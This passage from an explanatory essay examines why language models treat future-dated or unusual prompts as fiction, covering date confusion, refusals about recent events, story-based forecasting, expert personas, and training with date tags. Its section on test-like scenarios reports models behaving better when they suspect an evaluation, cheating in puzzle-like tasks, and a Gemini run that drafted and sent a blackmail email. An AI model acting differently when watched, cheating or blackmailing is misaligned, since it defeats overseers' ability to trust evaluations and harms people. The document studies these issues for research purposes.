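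Some people also suspect that Google trained Gemini on the tests themselves, because Gemini 3 can reproduce the "canary string" of BIG-bench, a large collection of language model tests. A canary string is a unique code that test creators put in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. But the string also appears on web pages that discuss it, and *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that Google filters its data by looking for the contents of tests rather than the string. Gemini could therefore have learned the string without seeing the tests. Even if it did train on them, that would better explain why it expects to be tested than why it rejects a date.

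Resistance to manipulation could also play a part. People who try to take control of a language model often try to persuade it of something odd about its situation, and developers train models to resist this. A user who claims that it is a year later than the model's data suggests could trigger the same resistance. This explanation fits Karpathy's conversation well, since Gemini kept looking for the trick, but it fits the newsletter poorly, since the model accepted the supposed fiction and helped with it.

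Missing information contributed in some cases. Users of Gemini 2.5 reported that the web version gave the right date, while the version in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, responded as if it were 2024. A reply in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* attributes the difference to the web version's tools, such as search. But missing information cannot explain jefftk's examples, where the prompt gave the correct date and the search results confirmed it.

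Researchers with access to the base version of Gemini 3 Flash have tested the role of post-training more directly. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, with 10,000 prompts from the post-training data of OLMo, an openly documented model. They changed only the source of the responses. They measured date confusion with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026.

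The confusion persisted when the responses came from Gemini 3.1 Pro but not when they came from OLMo's own data, and responses from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave a similar result to OLMo's data. All these versions had the same pretraining, so hypothetical writing about the future in the pretraining data can't be the whole explanation.

The researchers then mixed the two sets of responses. Confusion rose smoothly with the share that came from Gemini. The prompts that mentioned dates mattered most, though they were only about 5 to 10% of the total. Gemini's responses to these prompts produced the confusion even when OLMo's data supplied all the others, and OLMo's responses to them prevented it even when Gemini supplied the rest. But deleting the date prompts from the Gemini set had almost no effect, perhaps because the remaining responses contained traces of the same doubt.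 Developers may therefore have to add examples in which a model accepts an unfamiliar date, as well as remove examples of doubt.

This experiment doesn't refute the explanation from hypothetical text, because the doubts in Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses could originally have come from pretraining, reinforcement learning or an older model's responses. But it does show that post-training can keep or remove the habit, so a chat model's reaction to a paper from 2045 may depend less on how many novels its training data contains than on a few hundred example conversations that mention dates.

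Changing how a model uses tense seems harder. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on conversations with altered years, and the year implied by verb tenses reached the target in only one. So a developer might produce a model that accepts the date in its prompt but still writes about last month in the future tense.

Newer versions of Gemini have not clearly solved the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more confusion about the 2026 documents than the models trained on its responses. No published measurement seems to cover models released in the second half of 2026.

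### Questions about events after the cutoff

A model can also respond to an unfamiliar event by saying that it doesn't know, instead of doubting the evidence. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured how often models do this, using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. They hand-picked questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of an unexpected death.

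The researchers sorted each model's answers by event date and used a statistical method to find where accuracy dropped sharply. Some models had two sharp drops, perhaps because different stages of training used data from different periods. For events after the last drop, the rate of refusals and other evasive answers ranged from 13% to 99% across models.

| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Last sharp drop in accuracy | Refusals after the drop |
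|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | June 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | May 2024 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

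The prompt told the models not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if they didn't know. High rates therefore partly reflect how well a model follows instructions, and the rates would probably be lower in ordinary conversation. Pęzik and colleagues compare two sizes of Gemma 3 and suggest that smaller models may be more likely to invent answers about events after the cutoff.

A model that answers "I don't know" leaves open the possibility that the event happened, rather than treating the question as fiction. The 99% for Gemini 2.5 Flash contrasts with users' complaints in the same year that Gemini 2.5 rejected their evidence about the date. The complaints may be about a different version, but the form of the request could also matter. A short question with an easy way to decline doesn't require the model to explain where a strange document came from.

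Some answers deny the event instead. The researchers mention the question "On what date did George Foreman die?" The boxer died in March 2025, but a model with older data might reply that he is still alive, because it assumes that nothing has changed since then. The benchmark doesn't report how common such denials are, so it can't show how often models take a recent event for an invention.

Models often state training cutoffs that are too early. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, about two years before the drop in its accuracy. GPT-3.5 gives the same date for itself, so the newer model may have picked it up from text written by or about an older OpenAI model. An early estimate could lead a model to treat documents from a period its training data covers as suspect. But a model may not use its stated estimate when interpreting documents, since the verb tenses of base models imply a much more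 accurate date.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The event was recent and extraordinary, and several chatbots denied it. When the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it hours later, the reply began "That didn't happen". Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT then suggested sensational headlines and misinformation on social media might have caused confusion. The AI search service Perplexity also got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

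Perplexity's reply came closer to treating the event as fiction, attributing reports of the capture to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios rather than factual events", according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). In Spain, Levante-EMV's *La IA falla con Venezuela* (2026) reported that when users showed chatbots screenshots of the news, the chatbots called them fakes or rumours. About a day later, the answers were correct.

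*Wired* described the errors as expected for models with a training cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it tested. CJR disagreed. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January and got the right answer from a web search. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the centre blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search. A test that Republic World (2026) published the same day supports this explanation. ChatGPT still treated the capture as speculative, while Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed it.

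ChatGPT didn't have the news because it failed to search, but that doesn't explain why it denied the event. It could have answered that it had no information about January 2026. GPT-4o nearly always declined to answer ordinary news questions when the prompt gave it that option. The difference might come from the wording of the prompt, the newer model or the strangeness of the event. None of the press tests included an ordinary event from the same day, such as a football result, which would have helped separate these causes.

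Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to CJR, the flag led the system to use less computation on the question and perhaps rely on old data. If the strangeness of the claim triggered the flag, the system checked less thoroughly the kind of claim that most needed checking. The same could happen with an account of a scientific breakthrough, although no search could confirm a paper from 2045.

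In these replies the models mostly treated true reports as misinformation. This fits the earlier argument that an impossible claim in a sober style may suggest a hoax sooner than a story. The replies also show that a true claim can be recent and still be disbelieved. The false report about Indonesia and BRICS, which Llama learned readily, was also recent but much more ordinary.

### Scenarios that look like tests

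A prompt can also seem invented when its date is ordinary. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgement, stated or internal, that it is being tested rather than used for real. Unlike Gemini's doubts about 2025, this judgement is often correct, because testers usually write fictional scenarios to see how models behave under temptation.

In a well-known example, published in 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether a model would resort to blackmail. The model plays an AI assistant at a company and learns from its emails that an executive is having an affair. The executive is minutes away from deleting the assistant, and other details rule out an honest way to stop him. Almost every fact in the emails serves the plot, as in a short story, and a good text predictor is likely to detect the resemblance.

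Many researchers worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test, making it look safer than it is. Anthropic reported some evidence of this in a version of Claude Opus, which had a lower rate of misaligned behaviour when its reasoning mentioned an evaluation. The rate rose when researchers altered the model's activations to make such remarks less frequent. This is better evidence of causation than a comparison between runs, because the runs in which a model mentions a test may differ in other ways. But changing the activations could have affected more than the model's recognition of the test.

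Gemini shows a different pattern. Researchers ran it in three sets of scenarios and had another language model read its full reasoning. In 400 runs, Gemini had to carry out tasks that conflicted with ethics, such as completing a clinic's patient records before an audit even though some data was missing. In 60 runs, it had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints and could find ways to cheat. The remaining 100 runs used a version of the blackmail scenario.

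When Gemini's reasoning clearly described a scenario as contrived, its rate of unethical actions was hardly lower than usual on average, but the rate varied widely with what it took the scenario for. The rate was lower than usual when Gemini took the scenario for a safety test or a trap, and higher when it took it for a puzzle or a simulation. Its reasoning often compared the situation to a "capture the flag" contest, a security exercise in which participants are supposed to break in and finding the hidden answer would be a legitimate solution.

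This comparison can't show that Gemini's interpretation of the scenario caused its behaviour. The number game looks like a puzzle and also makes cheating easy. If many of the "puzzle" runs came from that game, they would contain more cheating even if the interpretation had no effect. The judge was also a Gemini model, and it could count only suspicions stated in the reasoning.

The talk of simulation might also be an excuse. A model inclined to blackmail somebody might generate a reason why the blackmail would do no harm. The researchers doubted this, since models in such tests are judged on what they do, and a private excuse wouldn't improve the result. That seems right if the excuse has to be a deliberate strategy. But reinforcement learning could favour any reasoning that ends in a rewarded action, so a model could pick up convenient reasoning without planning to deceive anyone.

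In a few runs, neither account fits. In the blackmail scenario, Gemini's reasoning identified the prompt as related to AI safety and praised the blackmail email it had drafted. Gemini then sent the email. Its reasoning elsewhere called a prompt "an incredibly clever puzzle", so it may have treated the scenario as a puzzle to solve even while noting that this could be a safety test.

A model can also recognise a test but misjudge its purpose. OpenAI gives the example of a model that correctly identifies an alignment evaluation but concludes that it rewards following every instruction, when the model is supposed to refuse dangerous ones. OpenAI found that such reasoning made it hard to tell even whether the model thinks it is in an alignment evaluation.

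"The model thinks it's fiction" is therefore also too coarse a description for future-dated prompts, because chat models that don't accept the date can still respond in very different ways. A model that treats a paper from 2045 as a puzzle might work hard on the mathematics. If it treats the paper as a story, it may supply whatever proof the plot requires, and if it treats the paper as a possible test of honesty, it may decline to continue.

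Gemini sometimes takes real work for a simulation. Blair also reports that it often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%, and another user saw it doubt the date in a substantial fraction of ordinary coding sessions. In experiments, it acted less ethically in the runs where it called the scenario a simulation. This makes it a poor plan to keep the world strange so that models always suspect a test and behave well, as some people have jokingly suggested.

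Nobody seems to have tested whether taking the present for fiction leads models to take strange scenarios for fiction too. Researchers could give a model the same task, with an opportunity to cheat, under today's date and under a date well before its training cutoff. If the model cheated more often with today's date, and more often mentioned a simulation in its reasoning, then doubts about the present would be a safety problem as well as a waste of tokens.

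## Whether a fictional frame makes the content worse

Gemini gave Blair ordinary edits even though it treated her newsletter as fiction in its reasoning, so a model can misjudge a document and still do useful work on it. But editing is an easy case, because a misplaced comma is an error in both novels and news reports. The fictional frame could matter more when a model writes a research paper, because a fictional paper, unlike a real one, doesn't need a result that holds.

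### From genre to quality

A novelist can describe a mathematical discovery without including the derivation, because readers of a novel, unlike a journal's referees, only have to believe that a character has found a proof. Most of them would skip the derivation, and most novelists couldn't write it. A model that predicts novels well will leave it out too. The introduction that GPT-3.5 wrote under the ARC label would fit equally well in such a novel or in a real report.

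The argument that a fictional frame makes the content worse is much stronger for unknown results than for known ones. Fiction contains plenty of correct science, since novelists can look up the symptoms of kidney stones and crime writers often know a lot about poisons, but very little of that science was new when they wrote it. Journals are full of new derivations, so a model trained on them has had a lot of practice predicting such text. A prompt that reads as fiction may lose the benefit of that practice.

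A fictional frame could also leave a model less room to reason. Language models do much of their reasoning in the text they write, and a scene with dialogue has less space for algebra than a proof does. A reasoning model could solve the problem in its chain of thought and then have a character state the solution. If lack of space is the main cause, fiction should worsen base models' answers most and reasoning models' answers least.

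### Praise that nobody would believe

Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, describes another problem with superior-author prompts. If a prompt says that a character called Jane has an IQ of 9000, the text is probably fiction, because a truthful narrator is unlikely to write that, and fictional characters whom the narrator calls intelligent often make stupid mistakes. Nardo adds that mainstream fiction tends to assert intelligence without showing it, for example by saying that a character speaks a dozen languages or having her beat a supposed grandmaster at chess.

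Nardo accepts that more believable praise can improve accuracy, so accuracy should rise with praise up to a point and then fall. Suppose that a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it continues factual text about an expert, 50% when it continues a story about a genius, and 65% when the prompt doesn't describe the speaker. If calling the speaker a "professor of physics" leaves a 95% chance that the text is factual, accuracy is 0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 50%, or 78.5%. If claiming an IQ of 9000 leaves only a 5% chance, accuracy is 51.5%, which is lower than with no description at all.

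Jermyn's "world's best alignment researcher" is harder to classify as fact or fiction. The description must be true of someone, but a sentence that introduces her in those words could come from a press release, a profile or a novel. Chat models also receive many prompts from users who flatter them in the hope of better answers, so they may treat an IQ of 9000 as a user's trick rather than a narrator's claim.

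### Forecasts told as stories

The best evidence that fiction can help comes from *Can Base ChatGPT be Used for Forecasting without Additional Optimization?* (2024), by Pham and Cunningham, two economists at Baylor University. In the spring of 2023, they asked ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 about events of 2022, whose outcomes they already knew. The training data of both models ended in September 2021, so it supposedly contained no information about those events.

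For the Oscars, the direct prompt listed the nominees and asked which one was most likely to win. The story prompt listed the same nominees and asked for a scene in which a family watches the ceremony, ending with the presenter's announcement. Two research assistants ran each prompt 50 times, for 100 trials in all.

| Award and winner | GPT-4, direct | GPT-4, story | GPT-3.5, direct | GPT-3.5, story |
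|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Actor, Will Smith | 19% | 97% | 17% | 80% |
| Best Supporting Actor, Troy Kotsur | 25% | 100% | 1% | 2% |
| Best Supporting Actress, Ariana DeBose | 35% | 99% | 34% | 73% |
| Best Actress, Jessica Chastain | 13% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Best Picture, *CODA* | 2% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

For every award, GPT-4 named the winner more often in a story than outside one, although it still missed Best Picture most of the time. A fictional frame therefore does not always make content worse.

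However, GPT-4 made no prediction in 48 of the 100 direct trials for Best Actor and gave several names in another 26. Of the 26 answers that named one man, 19 (73%) named Smith. The scene had to end with a winner, so GPT-4 almost always chose one. Refusals explain less of the gap for Best Actress, where about 22% of the direct answers with a single name named Chastain, compared with 42% of the stories. Random guessing among five nominees would give 20%.

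Having to choose a winner also led GPT-3.5 to make confident mistakes. It gave Best Supporting Actor to J. K. Simmons in 83% of its stories and Best Actress to Olivia Colman in 69%, but neither won.

The Oscar comparison rests on five results, so the number of trials makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A hundred stories about one award show how consistently a model picks the same person, but they can be checked against only one actual winner.

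GPT-4 might also have known some of them. According to OpenAI's technical report, its training data included a small amount of text from after September 2021. Pham and Cunningham checked for such leaks by asking about lottery numbers, a basketball tournament and box office figures from early 2022, and both models failed. This suggests that little had leaked, but the 2022 Oscars, where Smith slapped the comedian Chris Rock on stage, received far more coverage than a lottery draw, so GPT-4 could still have been trained on reports of the ceremony.

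Their repeat of the experiment in May 2024 casts more doubt on the benefit of stories, which had almost no advantage once ChatGPT-3.5 would answer directly. By then the model had training data up to January 2022, two months before the ceremony, so it was still forecasting. With either prompt, it named Smith in every trial and never named *CODA*. It named Chastain in 52% of direct answers and 53% of stories.

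The newer GPT-4 had training data up to December 2023, after the ceremony. It named *CODA* in every story but in only 2% of direct answers. The direct prompt still asked which film was "most likely" to win, which may have led GPT-4 to answer as if the ceremony had not happened yet. In this case, the story let the model use what it had learned.

### Inflation according to Jerome Powell

Pham and Cunningham also asked for monthly US inflation and unemployment figures. Both models refused every direct request, so this part of the study can only compare two stories. In one, an unnamed economist lectures to undergraduates. In the other, Jerome Powell, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives a speech in October 2022 and lists the figures for the past year.

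GPT-4 did better as Powell. Its unemployment figures followed the real decline closely. Its inflation figures were much less precise: for October 2021, the middle 90% ran from 2.5% to 6.25%. This range included the public's expected inflation, as measured by a University of Michigan survey, in every month, but actual inflation fell outside it in eight months. With the lecturer, the range did not include actual inflation in most months.

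The speakers differed in role as well as name. The lecturer was explaining the Phillips curve, a textbook relation between inflation and unemployment, and lecturers often make up round numbers to illustrate such a relation, whereas a central banker reports official statistics. The type of document inside a story may therefore affect how accurate the story is. For example, a novel that quotes a laboratory notebook might contain better science than one that quotes a press conference.

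In another version of the Powell prompt, the economists added that Russia had invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and that the United States and Europe were leading an embargo on Russian oil and gas. GPT-4's inflation and unemployment figures both became less accurate, even though true news should improve a forecast. The inflation figures also became lower, although an energy embargo should raise prices.

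Perhaps the invasion, which came after the training cutoff, made the scene look more like a political thriller. GPT-4 may also have handled the economics badly, or the extra sentences may have disturbed its answers regardless of their content. Adding an equally long description of an invented event, or of a dull real one, would have helped to separate these explanations.

### A larger test with newer models

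A later study modelled on this one, Lu's *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), found the opposite. Lu tested 12 models on 334 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions dated from July to September 2024, after the models' training cutoffs, and both prompts included the same summaries of recent news.

The story prompt asked for a film script set the day after the outcome was due. In it, two well-known forecasters, Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock, discuss what happened and what probability they had given it. The direct prompt asked for a probability after careful analysis.

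Lu measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of something that happens scores 0.04, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Judged by the median of five answers to each question, 11 of the 12 models did worse with the story, and the average score rose by about 0.04 (higher is worse). OpenAI's o3, the best forecaster when asked directly, went from 0.135 to 0.199. DeepSeek-v3 went from 0.180 to 0.269, worse than answering 50% every time. GPT-4o hardly changed, and one of the Qwen models improved slightly. On a second set of 130 questions, 10 of the 12 did worse with the story.

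The models answered nearly all the direct questions, so refusals can't have distorted this comparison much. Differences in answer length could have, because Lu limited the script to 150 words, while the direct prompt included instructions to start from base rates, weigh evidence on both sides and check the work. In a fair comparison, both prompts would include the same request for analysis, with the script added at the end.

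The word limit probably doesn't explain the whole loss, because reasoning models such as o3 can work on a question before writing either kind of answer, and o3's score still rose by almost half. The loss might also come from the rule that the forecasters in the script are never wrong, which could push a model toward extreme probabilities. But the two Claude models were underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time.

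Lu's study has far more questions than Pham and Cunningham's, and the story also lost most of its advantage when their test was repeated in 2024. The 2023 gains therefore seem to have arisen largely because the models avoided making forecasts when asked directly. But Lu's newest model dates from June 2025, and later models may lose less accuracy when they write fiction.

A fictional frame may also do more harm to research than to forecasts. A script about an election has to say who won, and naming the right person takes no more words than naming the wrong one, but a story about a theorem can leave out the proof.

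### Trials of expert personas

Researchers have tested believable expert *personas*, roles assigned by prompts such as "You are an expert in algebra", much more thoroughly than impossible ones. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2023), an early study of 162 roles, found that personas in the system prompt did not improve performance, though accuracy tended to be slightly higher for roles and wordings that were more predictable to the models. This fits Nardo's warning about outlandish descriptions only loosely, because the roles were ordinary ones such as software engineer.

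In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on 27 mathematics, reasoning and factual knowledge tasks with checkable answers. Giving a model an expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the persona. Physics and engineering expert personas did not improve performance in their own fields and sometimes harmed it.

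The gains were small. Each step up in the persona's education raised accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. Each step in specialisation, for instance from mathematics to abstract algebra, raised it by 0.8 points, and each step towards a closer match between the persona's field and the question raised it by 0.2. If the 0.8-point gain continued beyond the human range, an author five steps above the best specialist would add only four points. The gain may not continue, since the persona with a graduate education already broke the upward trend.

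Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that irrelevant persona details sometimes affected accuracy more than expertise did. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour lowered accuracy significantly in many tasks, in the worst case by almost 30 points. They report the worst persona in each group, so a typical name lowers accuracy much less. Still, a heading dated 2045 might lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to fiction.

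A more recent study, *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026), found that expert personas reduce accuracy on factual questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with a minimal expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model without a persona correctly calculated that two dice total at least 3 with probability 35/36. With a mathematics expert persona, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

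The two studies disagree on whether expert personas reduce accuracy. Persona length can't fully explain the disagreement, because even the shortest persona lowered the MMLU score. How well the persona fits the question may matter more. In *Principled Personas*, the clearest gains came from personas that a model wrote for each individual question, while Hu and colleagues used eight broad experts and four general roles.

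When another language model graded answers to open-ended questions out of 10, expert personas raised science and engineering scores by 0.60 but lowered coding scores by 0.65. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain in science to a more structured format rather than added knowledge. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* that expert roles made answers deeper but less clear, and that plain prompts did better on conceptual questions in science and technology. A superior-author prompt could therefore raise a grader's scores without improving the research.

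Reasoning models may respond differently to personas. Hu and colleagues tested two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Every persona, whatever its supposed field, raised the models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, so the extra text seems to have helped more than the expertise did.

These trials used models that had already learned to answer as well as they could. A base model doesn't do this by default. It may continue a physics question as an average forum user would, so attributing the answer to a professor could make a much larger difference. The original proposal was about base models, so small effects in chat models don't refute it.

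### An experiment with dated headings

None of these trials gives a model the same scientific problem under different dates. An experiment that did so would test the objection from fiction directly. Researchers would write the opening of a paper, stopping where the derivation should begin, and make four versions that differ only in the heading, with three dated 2019, 2026 and 2045 and the fourth undated. They would give all four to an open base model and to its post-trained version.

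The problems need checkable answers. Theorems written for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof, would work well, and could include some nobody has proved. The answers to other problems could be numbers, or programs that can be tested. For research that no program can check, experts would grade the continuations after an editor had removed the heading and any mention of a date. The problems should also be neither too easy nor too hard, because if a model solves nearly all of them, or hardly any, its scores can't differ much between headings.

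Earlier trials suggest several precautions. Each version should allow the same amount of working, or the experiment will repeat the weakness of Lu's. The researchers should count refusals separately, since refusals distorted the Oscar results. They should also use several years in place of each date, such as 2043 to 2047, and several wordings of the heading, because changing a name or a colour can change accuracy. The variation within each group would show how much difference an irrelevant change makes.

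A fifth version should say explicitly that the paper comes from a short story. If accuracy stays the same, it hardly matters whether a model reads the 2045 date as a sign of fiction. If accuracy falls for the version labelled as a story but not for the one dated 2045, the model probably treats the date as a typo or ignores it. If accuracy falls for both, that would support the objection, particularly if the model states more results without deriving them. Higher accuracy with the 2045 date than with 2026 would favour the original proposal.

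The researchers could also sort the continuations into stories, papers and parodies, and check whether the bad answers come mostly from the stories. But a model might write a story because it can't solve the problem, in which case the failure would cause the fiction. Comparing headings avoids this difficulty because the researchers choose the heading before the model writes anything.

If a model solves about half the problems, the experiment would need about 1,600 independent answers per heading to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Using the same problems under every heading would reduce that number. Sampling a few problems hundreds of times would not be a substitute, because repeated answers to one problem reveal little about the heading's effect on others, just as a hundred stories about one Oscar count as a single forecast.

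A second round could keep the date fixed and vary the author, from an unnamed author to a professor to someone with an IQ of 9000. If Nardo's argument is right, accuracy will rise and then fall across this range. The pattern should be clearest in base models, since post-training may have taught chat models to ignore flattery.

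## Ways to make a model treat the frame as real

If a model treats a paper dated 2045 as fiction, one could make the prompt more convincing or train models to interpret such prompts differently. Hubinger and colleagues suggested several ways to do this in 2023 and expected the problem to be solvable in the long run. Researchers have since tested parts of these methods, though rarely on anything like a research paper from the distant future.

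### Adding independent evidence

A prompt could include evidence that a hoax would lack. If a model might mistake a textbook for an April Fools' post, Hubinger and colleagues suggest showing that the textbook was online on several days and did not first appear on 1 April. The prompt could also include technical analyses from other sources, news reports, and cryptographically signed statements from alignment researchers that the textbook's solution is valid.

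How much this helps depends on whether the evidence looks independent. Suppose the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the textbook being genuine, and a favourable review is ten times as likely to accompany a genuine textbook as a fake one. Three independent reviews would make the odds even. But someone who invents a textbook and one review can easily invent two more, so the second and third add little and the odds stay near 100 to 1 against. Because all the reviews appear in one prompt, it is natural to infer that one person wrote them. The future references in the worked example had a similar weakness, since a novelist could invent those too.

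A digital signature is better evidence than a review because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid one. However, researchers can't sign a textbook that doesn't exist yet, and an invented signature would fail a proper check. A language model without a calculator probably couldn't do that check, so a fake signature might work, but only about as well as a fake review.

No published experiment seems to have measured how such additions change what a model writes.

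### Tagging text with its date and source

*Metadata conditioning* means training a model on text tagged with its true date and source, so that a user can set these tags in a prompt. A novel written in 2020 and set in 2045 would carry a 2020 tag. The model could then learn that a date inside a text may be invented but the tag is reliable. If a user tagged a post with the date 2045 and the Alignment Forum as its source, the tags would be inconsistent with the post being fiction written today.

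Hubinger and colleagues would place the tags at random points in each document, an idea they credit to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. A user could then insert the start of a tag after any text and see which date and source the model predicts. This would measure fairly directly how the model interprets a prompt, without having to ask it.

Another proposal is for developers to commit to using only genuine tags in training, and to make this commitment obvious to the model. Otherwise the model might treat a document tagged 2045 as mislabelled. A false tag in a prompt should do no harm, provided the model has learned to predict its training data and not text people give it later.

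Even if the tags are perfect, no training document has a 2045 tag. Putting that tag in a prompt rules out novels and hoaxes, but the model must still extrapolate from earlier years to predict what a real document from 2045 would say.

Experiments with source tags give some reason to expect that models can handle an unfamiliar tag. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten tests, matching a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens.

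The domain names also affected the model's answers. On a test of common sense, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the domain name of a trivia site, 54.7% with no domain name and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. When the researchers invented a suitable domain name for each of the ten tests, such as one for a quiz site, the model's average score rose by 0.5 points, compared with 0.1 points for the standard model.

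An invented web address is similar to a date tag that never occurred in training. The model can interpret the address from the familiar words in it, and might interpret "2045" from its place in the sequence of years. But the gain was only half a point, and the team ran each experiment once. Replacing every domain name with a random string saved as much data, so the saving came from grouping pages by source and doesn't show that the model understood the names.

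Dhingra, Cole and colleagues had already tested date tags in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021). They trained T5, a Google model that fills gaps in text, on news from 2010 to 2018, with a prefix such as "year: 2014" before each example. They then asked it to fill in names and dates in news from 2019 and 2020, and to complete facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for. The scores below measure overlap with the right answer, out of 100.

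| Training | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| All years, no tags | 27.8 | 19.8 |
| 2018 only | 26.7 | 21.8 |
| All years, with year tags | 29.5 | 22.2 |

The tags helped with years the model had not seen in this training. But on the changing facts, a model trained only on 2018 did nearly as well. The tags may mainly have kept the latest answers separate from older ones, so that the model could reuse the 2018 answers for later years, which is sensible for 2019 but not for 2045. This explanation fits the improvement on news less well, because the 2018 model did worse there than the model without tags.

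Tags can also make a model worse at interpreting text that lacks them. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated documents from 32 variants of an artificial grammar, which stood in for different kinds of text. For some models, half of the training documents carried tags identifying their variant. The researchers then gave each model the start of an untagged document to continue.

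Given a five-token prompt, the model trained without tags produced a grammatical continuation 81% of the time, while the model trained with full tags never did. With 25 tokens, both succeeded a little over 80% of the time. Training with tags reduced prediction error only when the prompt also included them.

A model that can rely on tags seems to get less practice at inferring a document's type from its opening words. A bare heading dated 2045 might therefore mislead a model trained with tags more than a standard one. Gao and colleagues ended training with an untagged phase to prevent such problems. Without that phase, the model's average on untagged prompts fell to 50.3, compared with 55.7 for the standard model.

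It is also hard to find out when a text was written. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a separate training set for each year from 2013 to 2024, with pages assigned by the date a crawler collected them. This keeps later text out, but a page collected in 2020 may contain an essay from 1995. If a developer used collection dates as tags, the model would learn that a tag often differs from the date of writing, so a 2045 tag would be weaker evidence that a text was written in 2045.

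### Training in order of date

Developers usually shuffle training documents, so a model may process an article from 2020 before one from 2012. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training in date order instead. Each new document would then be later than those the model had already processed, so predicting text dated shortly after the end of training would be the same task. The model would also process genuine documents with unfamiliar dates throughout training, so a new date should no longer suggest that a document is invented.

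Training a model to predict far ahead is difficult because, if the training text covers every month, the model only ever has to predict slightly ahead. Developers could leave long gaps in the data, but 35 years of text has room for only one separate gap of 20 years. Hubinger and colleagues think a model that reliably predicts a short way ahead could reach further by repeating the process. But each step would build on the errors of the previous one, and they accept that long-range prediction is less likely to follow automatically.

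Training in strict date order also causes forgetting. The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes experiments by Santosh and colleagues in which this kind of training helped a model adapt to new trends but made it worse on older material. Shuffling removed the information about order. The best method kept the date order but mixed in older examples. For predicting the future, this is a compromise, because each new document is no longer always newer than everything the model has already seen.

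Date tags might reduce the need to retrain a model. Dhingra and colleagues updated their tagged model with newer text in a thirtieth of the training steps that retraining required, and the model kept what it had learned about earlier years.

*Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that a model's activations encode how recently it trained on a piece of information. If a model were trained on text in chronological order, this signal would roughly match the information's age and might help the model tell newer material from older. It is unknown whether the signal would help with a document newer than all of the model's training text.

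Another approach is to divide the model by date. *TiMoE* (2025) trains separate expert networks on text from different periods. For a dated prompt, it uses only the experts whose text is no later than that date. This suits questions about the past. For a prompt dated 2045, it would use every expert, but none would have learned from text written after the present.

### Choosing a less improbable frame

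A user could make the frame more plausible by replacing the researcher from 2050 with one who has spent thirty undisturbed years on the problem. Such a person could be writing today, so the model doesn't have to allow for training data from the future.

This frame is fairly ordinary in mathematics. Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem largely in secret for about seven years, and many mathematicians have spent whole careers on one group of problems. AI alignment is a much younger field, and hardly anyone has spent thirty years on it, let alone undisturbed. When applied to alignment, the frame again describes an author who is missing from the training data, although it departs less from reality than Jermyn's civilisation that banned fast chips.

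A user who still wants a future-dated prompt could ask for posts from five years ahead instead of fifty. For example, the prompt could request a post in which a researcher lists what the field should have worked on during those five years. A language model may handle this better than a request for a finished solution, because there is already evidence about which research directions look neglected.

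The drawback is that a modest frame gains little. Repeating the step would mean presenting the five years of predicted research as existing today, then asking for the next five. That second prompt would be much stranger than the first, because five years of progress appearing overnight is extremely improbable.

Developers could also make the frame less improbable to the model. Hubinger and colleagues suggest removing training text that contradicts it, such as statements that nobody has solved alignment. The risk is that the model learns to predict the filtered text, in which people never mention that the problem is open. It would then have less evidence against a claimed solution but no more information about what the solution is.

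### Giving chat models the date and search results

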